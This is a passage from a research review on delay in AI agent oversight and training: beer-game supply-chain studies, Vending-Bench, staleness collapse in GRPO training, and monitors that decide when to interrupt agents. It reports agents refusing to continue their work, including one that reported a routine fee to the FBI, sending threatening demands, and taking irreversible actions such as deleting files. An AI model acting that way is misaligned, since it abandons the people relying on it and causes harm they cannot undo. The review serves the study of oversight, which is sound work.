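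The models were steadier than people mainly because they avoided the most extreme orders. Without shared stock data, the median variance of orders was between 12 and 23 for the four teams that used a single model throughout, compared with 20 and 31 for two groups of human players. The mean variances differed much more, at 29 to 58 for the models and more than 1,000 for both human groups.

When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to just one agent, either the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that agent's own costs fell but the costs of the whole chain rose. Upgrading only the retailer helped a little, and upgrading all four agents helped most. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher costs to self-interest, but the game instructed each agent to minimise its own costs. The result still shows that a more capable agent can make a delayed system less stable if it acts on distorted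 information and has a narrow goal.

Results differ on whether sharing stock data steadies the models. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the variance of orders in all four single-model teams. Zhang and colleagues ran a 48-week version with 11 models, without reasoning modes, and found a significant improvement only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4, shared data made the retailer and wholesaler steadier, but the distributor's and factory's orders spiked sharply. An appendix to their paper also reports a significant improvement for Llama 3.3 70B, which contradicts the main results.

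Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical standard. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, and only one of Jiang and colleagues' four single-model teams would have met that threshold. But that team used DeepSeek-V3, which showed no significant benefit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The longer game may explain this, since instability had more time to build up. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents different instructions, asking them to minimise the team's costs.

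In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared five models on several inventory tasks. They measured the bullwhip effect by dividing the standard deviation of demand at one stage by that at the stage below. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best in a task with a single sales period but had the largest bullwhip effect in the beer game, with ratios of 19 and 29. A model's skill at an isolated decision is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a chain of delayed ones.

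Information about the other stages reduced two of Qwen-2.5-72B's ratios from 14 to 4 and from 23 to 11. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues found that the model was copying its partners' orders, so its apparent stability was not evidence of good judgement.

In another AIM-Bench task, one agent restocks a single location when both demand and delivery times are random. GPT-4o, which had the second-lowest costs in the beer game, had the highest costs here. GPT-4.1 did much better in this task than in the beer game. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models find uncertain timing harder to handle than uncertain amounts. They may be right, but the two tasks also differ in the number of agents and in other rules. A better test would make delivery times unpredictable and change nothing else.

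Instructions about risk can have an even larger effect. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents to be cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. Cautious agents over-ordered to avoid running out of beer and amplified the variance of orders at the factory about 54,000 times, compared with 109 for neutral agents and 246 for risk-seeking ones. Sharing information cut the figure for cautious agents to 378. With risk-seeking agents, it made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable but the factory's steadier. An instruction to be cautious can therefore destabilize a delayed system if the agent interprets caution as keeping a large reserve.

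### A delivery that was a few hours late

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests a different kind of mistake about delay. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Goods arrive a few days after the order, and a second agent then puts them into the machine. Each of nine models completed five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

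Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although they could arrive later that day. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to put into the machine. Waiting for the arrival email or checking the stock again would have solved the problem, but the agents often treated the error as a sign of some larger failure.

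In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping the money. It sent daily demands with deadlines that shrank to one second, while the fee used up its funds. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it noticed that the arrival email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

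Beer-game players behave as if a pending order did not exist. The vending agents made the opposite mistake, treating one as if it had already arrived. Both mistakes can lead to unnecessary corrections, but the vending agents' corrections changed their view of the task so much that they stopped running the business instead of oscillating around a target.

Lack of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of their history, but sales often stopped long after the history had exceeded that limit, an average of 51 days later for Sonnet. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse.

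Each model was run only five times, so these results are better evidence that this type of failure occurs than of how often it occurs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be applied to current agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes similar collapses, which it calls meltdowns, in several other studies of long-horizon agents. It proposes detecting them automatically from the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls, a measure of how unpredictable their sequence is. Such a detector might alert an overseer before an agent has spent weeks pursuing an imaginary fraud.

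### Managing a delay and overseeing an agent

Long-horizon agents often wait for the results of their actions. An agent might submit a job to a busy computer, look for the output too early, conclude that the job has failed and submit it again. Vending-Bench provides fairly direct evidence that language models can make this kind of mistake. A status message that distinguishes "pending" from "failed" could help, although the beer-game experiments suggest that models don't always make good use of extra information.

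No language model in these studies had to oversee another agent, and the beer game differs from oversight in the same ways whether people or models play it.

If the results carried over, a monitor built on a language model could issue different corrections for identical records of an agent's work, and delay could then widen the differences. Replacing one of several monitors with a stronger model might make the arrangement less stable. Limiting how far a single correction can change a setting might prevent the worst outcomes, as the budget cap did in the beer game.

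A direct test could put a language model in charge of one measurable setting, such as how readily an agent asks questions. Researchers would delay the model's reports by a fixed amount and repeat each run many times. They would then compare several fixed delays, which none of the comparisons described here did. This would show whether the swings grow with the delay, as the equations predict, and how much of the variation comes from the model's own inconsistency.

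## Training experiments with stale feedback

A language model can collapse in training when its updates rely on answers that an older copy of the model wrote. In experiments published in 2026, researchers varied the age of these answers and the size of each update. The most systematic set of runs stayed stable when the product of age and update size was small and collapsed when it was large. Delay theory would suggest this pattern, but the collapse doesn't look like an oscillation.

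### Why training uses old answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights based on how well its outputs score. Each adjustment is called an update. In most of these experiments, the model answers mathematics problems and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model answer each problem several times. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

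Writing the answers takes most of the computing time, and some answers are far longer than others. If every update waits for the slowest answer, much of the hardware stands idle. Many systems therefore let some processors write answers while others update the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on six processors. An update took 97 seconds on average when training waited for the answers, and 26 seconds when both ran at once.

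Saving this time means training on older data. Staleness is the number of updates by which the copy that wrote the answers lags behind the current model. If that copy receives new weights every eight updates, the first update after a refresh uses answers from the current model, and the eighth uses answers seven updates old. The average staleness is then 3.5, or (S − 1)/2 for an interval of S updates.

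The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, corresponds to correction strength, although it isn't a fraction of a measured error. The learning rates in these experiments are around one millionth.

GRPO has some protection against staleness, called clipping, but it did not prevent the collapses. Clipping compares the probability of each piece of text under the current model with its probability under the old copy. Once the two differ by more than about 20 percent in the direction that training favours, that piece stops contributing to the update.

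### Twelve combinations of interval and rate

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion weights, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the answers every 8, 16 or 32 updates, and tested each interval at four learning rates. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. They counted a run as collapsed when the average score of new answers dropped abruptly and severely.

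Both models gave the same results. Each cell below shows the interval multiplied by the rate, in millionths, and then the outcome.

| Interval in updates | Rate 1 millionth | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8: collapse at update 32 | 4: collapse at 64 | 1.6: stable | 0.8: stable |
| 16 | 16: collapse at 32 | 8: collapse at 64 | 3.2: collapse at 160 | 1.6: stable |
| 32 | 32: collapse at 32 | 16: collapse at 64 | 6.4: collapse at 160 | 3.2: collapse at 320 |

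Every run was stable when the product of interval and rate (in millionths) was 1.6 or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 or more. Doubling the interval therefore halves the usable rate. The highest stable rate in the table is 0.2 millionths with an interval of 8 and 0.1 millionths with an interval of 16. With an interval of 32, even 0.1 millionths is too high.

Song and colleagues then tried four lower rates, from 0.05 to 0.08 millionths, for the larger model at an interval of 32. All four runs were still stable after about 1,400 updates, so the limit there on the rate times the interval lies between 2.56 and 3.2 millionths.

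The limits at the shorter intervals are less certain. At an interval of 8, nobody tested a rate between 0.2 and 0.5. Making the interval four times as long therefore cut the usable rate by a factor of between 2 and 6.25. Exact inverse proportion would give a factor of 4, so the results fit the rule but don't establish it precisely.

Most combinations also ran only once per model, with a single random seed, the number that fixes the order of the problems and the random choices in the answers. The exceptions were the larger model's four collapsing runs at an interval of 32, which Song and colleagues repeated with two more seeds. At each rate, all three runs collapsed at the same recorded time, so chance is unlikely to explain the results at that interval. At the other two intervals, the main evidence against chance is that both models behaved alike.

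### How a lower rate can postpone the collapse

The collapse times in the table depend on the learning rate, not the interval. Every collapse came when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached 32 millionths. This would make sense if the weights kept moving in roughly the same direction and the model failed once they had moved a fixed distance. Smaller steps would then only take longer to cover that distance.

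A team can easily mistake such a delay for a solution. Suppose a team's model collapses at update 32 with an interval of 32, so the team cuts the learning rate to a tenth and trains for 300 updates. Scores on both the training problems and separate test problems may well improve, as they did at first in some of the unstable runs. The team concludes that the lower rate has solved the problem, but the model collapses at update 320.

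By the same arithmetic, the run at a rate of 0.08 millionths should have collapsed at update 400, but it was still stable a thousand updates later. Cutting the rate by a further fifth therefore brought the model below the stability limit.

The numbers differ between set-ups. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model from another family, on different problems and only at an interval of 16. At the three higher rates, it collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320. In each case, the rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was twice the figure for the Llama models. At the lowest rate, it was stable for about 800 updates. A team would have to find the limit and the time to collapse for its own model, then test its chosen settings for as long as it intends to train.

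### A warning sign that can come late

The similarity of consecutive gradients may be a warning sign. A gradient is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would most improve the score on a batch of answers. The similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In training without staleness, it stays close to 0.

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) found that it rose well before their models collapsed. With a staleness of 8, it spiked around update 180, about 40 updates before the collapse. With a staleness of 16, it was already rising at update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse.

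Song and colleagues got much less warning of a collapse close to the stability limit. At an interval of 32 and a rate of 0.1 millionths, the similarity in all three seeds fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

The way training scales its updates may explain the late rise. The similarity depends mostly on the weights with the largest and noisiest gradients. But AdamW, which turns gradients into updates in these studies, scales each weight's step to that weight's recent gradients, so weights with tiny gradients can move about as far as the others. In an illustration by Song and colleagues, a group of weights accounts for a millionth of the total noise and drifts at nearly full speed, yet the similarity is only about 0.0001. They did not measure which weights drifted in the actual runs.

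### Two different results on timing

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of one millionth. Training was stable without staleness but collapsed near update 220 with a staleness of 8, near 150 with 16 and near 130 with 32. For the Llama models at the same rate, the recorded time was 32 regardless of the interval. The contrast is surprising because the two studies share an author, Haofeng Xu, and used the same training software, clipping range and number of answers per update.

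Part of the difference may come from how Song and colleagues recorded time. They dated a collapse by the first refreshed copy that wrote bad answers, so every recorded time is a multiple of the refresh interval. At a rate of one millionth, the Llama models could have failed anywhere between updates 25 and 32 with an interval of 8, between 17 and 32 with an interval of 16, and between 1 and 32 with an interval of 32. Those ranges could hide a 41 percent fall like the one Xu and colleagues found between a staleness of 8 and 32.

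This can't be the whole explanation if the same percentages apply at other rates. At half the rate, the ranges are 57 to 64 for an interval of 8 and 49 to 64 for an interval of 16, so a fall of at most 23 percent could have gone unrecorded. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the collapse time fell by 32 percent between the same two intervals.

Qwen3-1.7B may also have been nearer its limit. In Song and colleagues' theory, a model drifts more slowly near its limit, so staleness affects the time to collapse until the drift reaches full speed. The collapse times of 220, 150 and 130 do level off in this way. But Xu and colleagues used only one learning rate, so their model's limit is unknown.

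The same number may also represent different ages of data in the two studies. Xu and colleagues define staleness as the number of updates by which the old copy lags, while Song and colleagues' interval of 32 gives an average lag of 15.5. If the lag in Xu and colleagues' runs was constant, their data were about twice as old, which should have made their model fail sooner, but it lasted four to seven times as long. Their model also generated answers with less randomness, and this or the difference between the models may matter more than the age of the data. Training one model in both set-ups and testing it after every update would help separate these explanations.

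### Remedies that researchers tested in 2026

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the rate to a tenth in training with a staleness of up to 10. This prevented an outright collapse, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They also tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, at a staleness of up to 12. The penalty did not prevent collapse, and it lowered the best score.

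Their own method lowers the rate only when the data become unreliable. To correct for staleness, they weight each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old copy. As the two models move apart, a few answers can get enormous weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

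Four answers with equal weights count as four, but four answers with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.6. The method divides the effective share of the batch by its value in training without staleness, then multiplies the learning rate by the square root of that ratio. If the share falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. The method also adjusts the scores to reduce noise. With both changes, training stayed stable at a staleness of up to 128.

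Xu and colleagues instead adjust updates according to how similar the new gradient is to the previous one. When the similarity exceeds 0.05, their method shrinks the part of the new gradient that points along the previous one. When the similarity is 0.3 or more, the method skips the update. A model trained this way remained stable at a staleness of 32, where ordinary GRPO collapsed.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, tighten the clipping for the tenth of the text whose probability has changed most since the old copy wrote it. They measure this change directly because counting updates would miss part of it. The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities even from identical weights. Their 30-billion-weight model collapsed after more than 420 training steps under two standard methods with an interval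 of 8. The Llama models had failed by update 32 at the same learning rate, one millionth, so limits don't carry over between set-ups.

Several older protections also prevented collapse in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Their method added a modest gain in accuracy. At an interval of 8, the best score on a 2024 mathematics competition was 34.8 percent with the method and 33.1 percent for the same configuration without it.

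Li and colleagues shorten the delay itself. An answer grows stale while the model writes it and while it waits to be used for training. If the pool of waiting answers exceeds a target size, their method discards the surplus, starting with the stalest. With 120 answers in the pool and a target of 90, the aim is to discard a quarter. The method makes some allowance for long answers, since they often belong to harder problems and discarding them all would leave mainly easy ones. An update takes 28 seconds, barely longer than without the method.

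The table shows average accuracy in percent for three of these remedies.

| Remedy and task | Without staleness | Stale, no new remedy | Stale, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: seven mathematics tests, staleness 16, Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 53.7 |
| Huang and colleagues: mathematics with tools, staleness up to 2 | 26.7 | collapsed | 27.8 |
| Li and colleagues: mathematics with tools, six tests | 45.1 | 29.2 | 47.9 |

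All three nearly matched or exceeded training without staleness, and Huang and colleagues' run took two fifths of the computing time. The table can't show which remedy is best, because the models and tests differ. A remedy that works in one set-up can also fail in another. M2PO, an earlier method that ignores text with extreme changes in probability, raised scores in the experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, but it collapsed in Huang and colleagues' set-up at a staleness of up to 12. Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO works with answers of one fixed age but not with a mixture of ages.

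Staleness may be especially harmful in training long-horizon agents. Li and colleagues' tool task requires the model to run code and continue from the result. Stale training without their remedy lowered performance by 16 percentage points on this task, compared with 5 on problems that the model answered in one go, though the two tasks used different models. Huang and colleagues' tool run collapsed with a staleness of no more than 2. Longer tasks also make the data older, because more updates take place before each task ends.

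### Drift or oscillation

The limit Song and colleagues found has the same form as the one in the delay equation, where the correction strength multiplied by the delay must stay below a constant, but they propose a different cause for it.

Suppose recent updates have moved the weights in one direction. Answers from the old copy then give a slightly wrong gradient, and the error grows with the distance between the old copy and the current model. If the error points in the direction the weights have just moved, it pushes them further that way, which increases both the distance and the error. Refreshing the old copy brings the distance back to zero, but the drift resumes if later updates keep the same direction.

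Song and colleagues describe this with a number s between 0 and 1, which measures how consistently the updates point one way. From one refresh to the next it changes according to

new s = Φ(γ · s)

where γ is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the average staleness, and Φ is a curve that levels off at 1. One curve they use as an illustration is Φ(r) = r/√(1 + r²). If γ is 0.8, an s of 0.5 falls to 0.37, then 0.28, and eventually to zero. If γ is 2, even an s of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59, and settles at 0.87. The limit in this example is γ = 1.

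In the delay equation, by contrast, every correction opposes the observed error and overshoots only because it comes late.

The timing of the collapses fits the delay equation poorly. The equation predicts that swings grow very slowly just past the limit, so a run slightly beyond it should last much longer before collapsing than one far beyond it. The larger Llama model at a product of 3.2 was at most 25 percent over its limit, yet it collapsed on the same schedule as runs with up to ten times that product. Xu and colleagues also kept training after the collapse and saw no recovery, whereas an oscillating model might have improved again for a while.

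But the simple drift formula also fits the timing poorly. With the illustrative curve, the larger Llama model at a rate of 0.2 millionths should last at least 1.6 times as long with an interval of 16 as with 32. Both runs have a recorded time of 160, and the coarse recording could hide a difference of at most a factor of 1.24. Song and colleagues point out that a different curve would let the drift start abruptly at high speed, but they have not measured the curve.

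They also haven't shown that the error pushes in the right direction. According to their calculations, GRPO's comparison of answers within large groups reinforces drift on problems that the model gets right less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones. Clipping tends to oppose drift. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare gradients from old and new answers at the same weights and track whether the weights keep moving in one direction.

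High similarity between gradients doesn't rule out a slow oscillation, which would also produce it. In the equation for periodic reviews, one full oscillation at the stability limit takes 66 updates when the data are 16 updates old, so consecutive corrections would point the same way except at the turning points.

With an interval of 32 updates and a rate of one millionth, the Llama models had already failed at the first refresh, so this run may involve neither repeated drift nor oscillation. All 32 updates had used answers from the original model, and none of those answers could reflect the effects of earlier updates. This resembles a reviewer sending 32 corrections based on one old report.

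The product rule on its own is weak evidence for any of these mechanisms. The distance between the current model and the old copy is at most roughly the learning rate times the number of updates since the last refresh, so any mechanism in which that distance causes the harm would probably produce a limit on this product. The rule does support the practical advice to make smaller corrections when feedback is older.

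This advice applies directly to agents in training but only by analogy to people who oversee agents at work, because the delayed signal in these experiments is an automatic score. The checker always gives the same answer the same score, and a fixed rule turns the scores into updates. A human overseer may misjudge an agent's work, react more strongly after a bad week, or notice that earlier corrections have not yet taken effect and wait.

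## Studies of when to interrupt a running agent

Language-model agents repair many of their own errors within a few steps, so a slower correction may arrive after the agent has already fixed the problem. An unneeded correction can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Researchers who study when to interrupt agents observe or interrupt real ones, so their results are more directly relevant to delayed oversight than those from beer games or training runs. But none has corrected an agent repeatedly at several fixed delays to see whether its behaviour oscillates.

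### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded agent runs. In most of them, the agent operates desktop programs and browsers with a mouse and keyboard. The rest are web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. For each of 1,403 errors, they noted the step at which it began and, where they could tell, the steps at which the agent noticed and resolved it. A step is one action, with the reasoning before it and the result after it.

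Agents repaired 54.8 percent of the errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8 percent of those in web tasks. The median repair took two steps in computer-use tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. When agents noticed an error, they usually did so after about one step, but the time they took to fix it varied much more. Of the computer-use errors that agents visibly noticed and eventually repaired, 73.3 percent took at most two further steps to fix.

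The web figure is less certain because the researchers may have missed some repairs in those records, which contain no screenshots. The repair rate also depends on the model. On computer-use tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8 percent and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4 percent. Today's agents run on later models and may well repair more.

After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their own repairs. If so, an overseer who always steps in might deprive an agent of useful experience. But the agent may have found that type of error easy from the start, which would also explain why it repaired the first one.

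### Corrections that arrive after the repair

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a correction arrives too late to be useful. Suppose a monitor notices every error in a computer-use task as soon as it occurs, and its correction takes effect two steps later. Of 100 errors, the agent would eventually repair about 55 without help. At least half of those repairs take no more than two steps, so about 27 or more of the 100 corrections would arrive after the agent had already fixed the error. With longer delays, that number rises towards 55. In web tasks, at least 16 of 100 corrections would be wasted with a delay of three steps, rising towards 33 with longer delays. The estimate assumes that repairs with no clear start or end, which the medians leave out, took about as long as the others.

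The monitor could instead wait two steps and correct the error only if it is still there. At most 73 of the 100 errors would remain, including the 45 that the agent would never repair. At least 62 percent of the remaining errors would therefore need correction, compared with 45 percent at the start. If the delayed correction takes effect at once, both monitors' corrections take effect two steps after the error, but the monitor that waits makes far fewer needless ones.

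By the time a developer reviews an overnight run, the agent has probably made nearly all the repairs it will make, but the log still lists every error. In the computer-use runs, agents made 1,202 errors and left 543 unrepaired, so a reviewer who relied on the log would count more than twice as many errors as remained. If the reviewer then adjusted the agent's general caution in proportion to that count, the correction would be more than twice as strong as intended. A delayed feedback loop is more stable when agents repair their own errors, but the overseer loses much of that benefit by continuing to count the repaired ones.

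### Predicting which errors will last

Duan and colleagues also developed ReCoF, a method that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will repair it. It uses the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Classifiers trained on past errors produce estimates, and a language model makes a separate prediction. A final stage is trained to weight each classifier's estimate based on the language model's prediction.

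ReCoF's predictions were right about 74 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The published scores imply that always predicting a repair would have been right 56, 63 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. About 70 percent of the errors that ReCoF predicted would last did. It missed a quarter of the lasting errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 40 percent with Kimi K2.5.

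Waiting two steps and checking again compares fairly well with this. By the estimate above, at least 62 percent of the errors still present would be lasting ones, and the overseer would miss no lasting errors. But the overseer would lose two steps and would have to recognise reliably whether an error was still there. ReCoF didn't have to detect errors, because the researchers supplied the location of each one.

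Duan and colleagues did not intervene, so their data show which errors agents repaired without help but not whether help would have fixed the others.

### When an interruption does harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did interrupt agents. They trained a small model as a critic that predicts whether a run will fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin. The success rate then changes by

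p · r − (1 − p) · d

Interruptions therefore help only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with household tasks in a text game, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, and the best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points.

On question-answering tasks, where the agents usually succeeded, interruptions hurt performance or made no difference. With MiniMax-M2.1, the success rate fell from 64 percent to 38 percent or less. This happened even though the critic was accurate. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time.

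Almost all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on its way to a correct answer. Another model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57 percent of the time with no interruptions, 53 percent when interruptions were allowed only after step 5, and 42 percent when half of all steps were interrupted at random. Waiting avoided much of the harm but did not make the interruptions useful. Vasudev and colleagues also tried giving more specific advice than the standard warnings, which didn't explain what was wrong. This helped Qwen-3-8B slightly but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate to 25 percent.

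### Varying the delay of a single correction

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, come closest to a direct test of delay. Their agent, built on Qwen3-14B, also did household tasks in a text game. A quarter of the way through a task, they showed it an observation that was two actions out of date. They then ran two continuations from the same point. In one, the agent carried on. In the other, the system issued an extra "look" command, either immediately or after one, two or four more actions, to show the agent its current surroundings.

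Among 93 tasks that the agent completed when left alone, immediately correcting an outdated observation raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. When the observation was accurate, the same correction lowered the success rate by 6.5 points.

The difference between these two effects measures how much more useful the correction is when something is wrong. It was 14 points with no delay, 18 after one action, 15 after two and 14 after four. The uncertainty in the no-delay case alone spans more than 20 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction loses value over four actions. It also can't show oscillation, because each run received at most one correction.

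Fresh information explains only part of the benefit. In a separate set of tasks with a four-action delay, the correction rescued ten tasks. A version that issued the same command but hid the result from the agent rescued eight of them. An overseer who sees an agent improve after a correction therefore can't assume that the advice was right.

### Reviewers who disagree about when to step in

A feedback loop needs a measure of error, and people may not agree on one. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators read the same 56-action run, in which a coding agent struggled with a bug and eventually fixed it. Following the same written instructions, they marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider or explain what was unclear.

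The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions as places to step in, but all three never marked the same action. Their agreement score was 0.047, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also disagreed about what to tell the agent. One annotator had at first marked 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. The score comes from a single run, and agreement scores are unstable when three people mark so few actions, so 0.047 should not be taken as typical.

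Other annotators agreed well on a narrower question. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed them 200 short excerpts from agent runs and asked whether the agent needed help and, in some cases, whether it had recovered. Agreement was between 0.82 and 0.89 on a similar scale. Many of the excerpts came from moments when an automated monitor had already detected a failure, so the annotators did not have to search a long run for the right moment.

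If two of Modgil's annotators took turns overseeing an agent, one would correct it 8 times and the other 15 times for the same behaviour, with only three corrections in common. The agent's instructions would then depend on who was overseeing it. Nobody could work out the correction strength either, because that requires agreement on what the error is. Teams could avoid much of this by tracking things they can count, such as repeated tool calls or edits outside the requested folder.

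An automated measure can be consistent but wrong. Modgil also tested a monitor that estimated an agent's "frustration" from its actions and raised an alarm above a fixed level. Once the score passed that level, it stayed above it, and the alarm sounded on 39 to 80 percent of all actions in five runs. Modgil first thought the agents were failing to recover, but later found that the monitor had no way to register a recovery. An overseer who relied on it would have kept correcting errors the agent had already fixed.

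### Wink, an observer that works alongside the agent

Wink monitors coding agents at Meta. Every few steps, it sends the record so far to a language-model observer, which looks for ignored instructions, loops and repeated tool errors. The agent keeps working during the check, and Wink adds any advice to the conversation after the first action the agent completes once the observer has answered. This avoids slowing the agent down, but the advice doesn't account for anything the agent did after the check began.

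In one test, the system called the observer every five steps. An error could then go unseen for up to four further steps, or two on average if errors are equally likely at every step. This wait is partly useful because the agent can make quick repairs before the observer looks. The observer's response time has no such benefit, since the agent may fix the error after the check but before the advice arrives. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that late advice was sometimes redundant for this reason, but not how often or how late it came.

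Agents recovered in 90.9 percent of 5,194 sessions with one intervention and in 79.1 percent of 5,360 sessions with several, as judged by a language model. These figures include agents that would have recovered anyway. Ji and colleagues, whose monitor is also called Sentry, copied 200 runs when a failure was detected and gave advice to only one copy of each. Even without advice, agents recovered in 33.5 percent of the runs, compared with 60.5 percent with advice. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and equal in 101.

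Comparisons with agents that received no advice show Wink's effect more clearly. In the test with checks every five steps, advice lowered the share of checks that found misbehaviour from 18.6 to 15.1 percent. In a separate 15-day trial on half of the live traffic, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent, and engineers stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session. These gains are modest, but they come from real work and show that somewhat late advice can still help on balance.

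### AgentTether, which spaces out its interventions

Agents can also stop following advice as a run goes on. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a diagnosis of an earlier failure and then let them retry the task. At first 99 percent followed the advice, but only 71 percent kept to it through step 5, and fewer than half through step 13. These figures probably overstate how quickly agents forget, because the researchers counted an agent as lapsed for good after a single violation. Even so, an overseer who sees such lapses has a reason to repeat the advice.

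AgentTether gives an agent advice repeatedly during a run, but it has several rules to prevent overcorrection. It leaves a gap between interventions, avoids repeating the same reminder and limits how often it can send an agent back to work. It stops intervening once the agent has taken all the expected corrective actions. The gap serves much the same purpose as the pauses Ferrell's operators made with their remote arm.

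Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed, with up to three new attempts at each. The agent solved 53 tasks with plain retries, 74 with advice before each new attempt, and 85 with that advice plus interventions during the attempt. Average time per task was 16.3 minutes with plain retries, 13.5 with advice alone and 15.6 with both.

With interventions during the run, the agent solved 13 banking tasks that it had not solved with advice alone, but failed 3 that it had. It received an average of 11.3 interventions on the 13 tasks and 29.3 on the 3. In the failed tasks, repeated warnings about a necessary action seem to have made the agent keep changing its plan instead of carrying it out. This looks like overcorrection, but three tasks is a very small sample, and difficult tasks may simply trigger more warnings. The researchers also did not test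 AgentTether without its gaps, so it is unclear how much the spacing contributed.

### AIR and errors that cannot be undone

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) measured how quickly an automated system can respond after harm has begun. AIR checks an agent's completed action against rules written in plain language, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the action broke a rule, AIR has the agent contain the damage and stop the task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. The table shows how many seconds each stage took.

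| Type of agent | Carrying out the task | Detecting the incident | Containing the damage and recovering | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated household robot | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Computer use | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Detection and containment together took between 17 and 38 seconds. The checks made harmless tasks about 40 percent longer for the two types of agent where the researchers measured this. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks.

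Even this speed is sometimes too slow. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, the researchers judged that nothing could reverse what the agent had done, such as deleting a file or posting private data online. AIR could then only prevent it from happening again. Waiting for the agent to correct itself makes no sense with such actions.

Waiting is easiest to justify when an error is easy to undo and the agent is likely to notice it. If an agent has typed into the wrong field, letting it take two more steps does little harm and may avoid a needless interruption. But if it is sending invoices to the wrong customers, each further step may add to the harm. ReInBench's repair rates don't capture this difference, because an agent can count as recovered if it finds another way to complete the task. For example, an agent that emails the wrong customer and then the right one could count as recovered,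 even though the wrong customer has already read the message.

An agent that misunderstands its task has little reason to correct itself. In the billing example, the agent assumed US dollars and every test passed, so it would probably have kept that assumption however long the overseer waited. The overseer could have paused the agent and asked the accountant about the currency before the agent wrote the thirty files.

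## Predictors and other ways to compensate for delay

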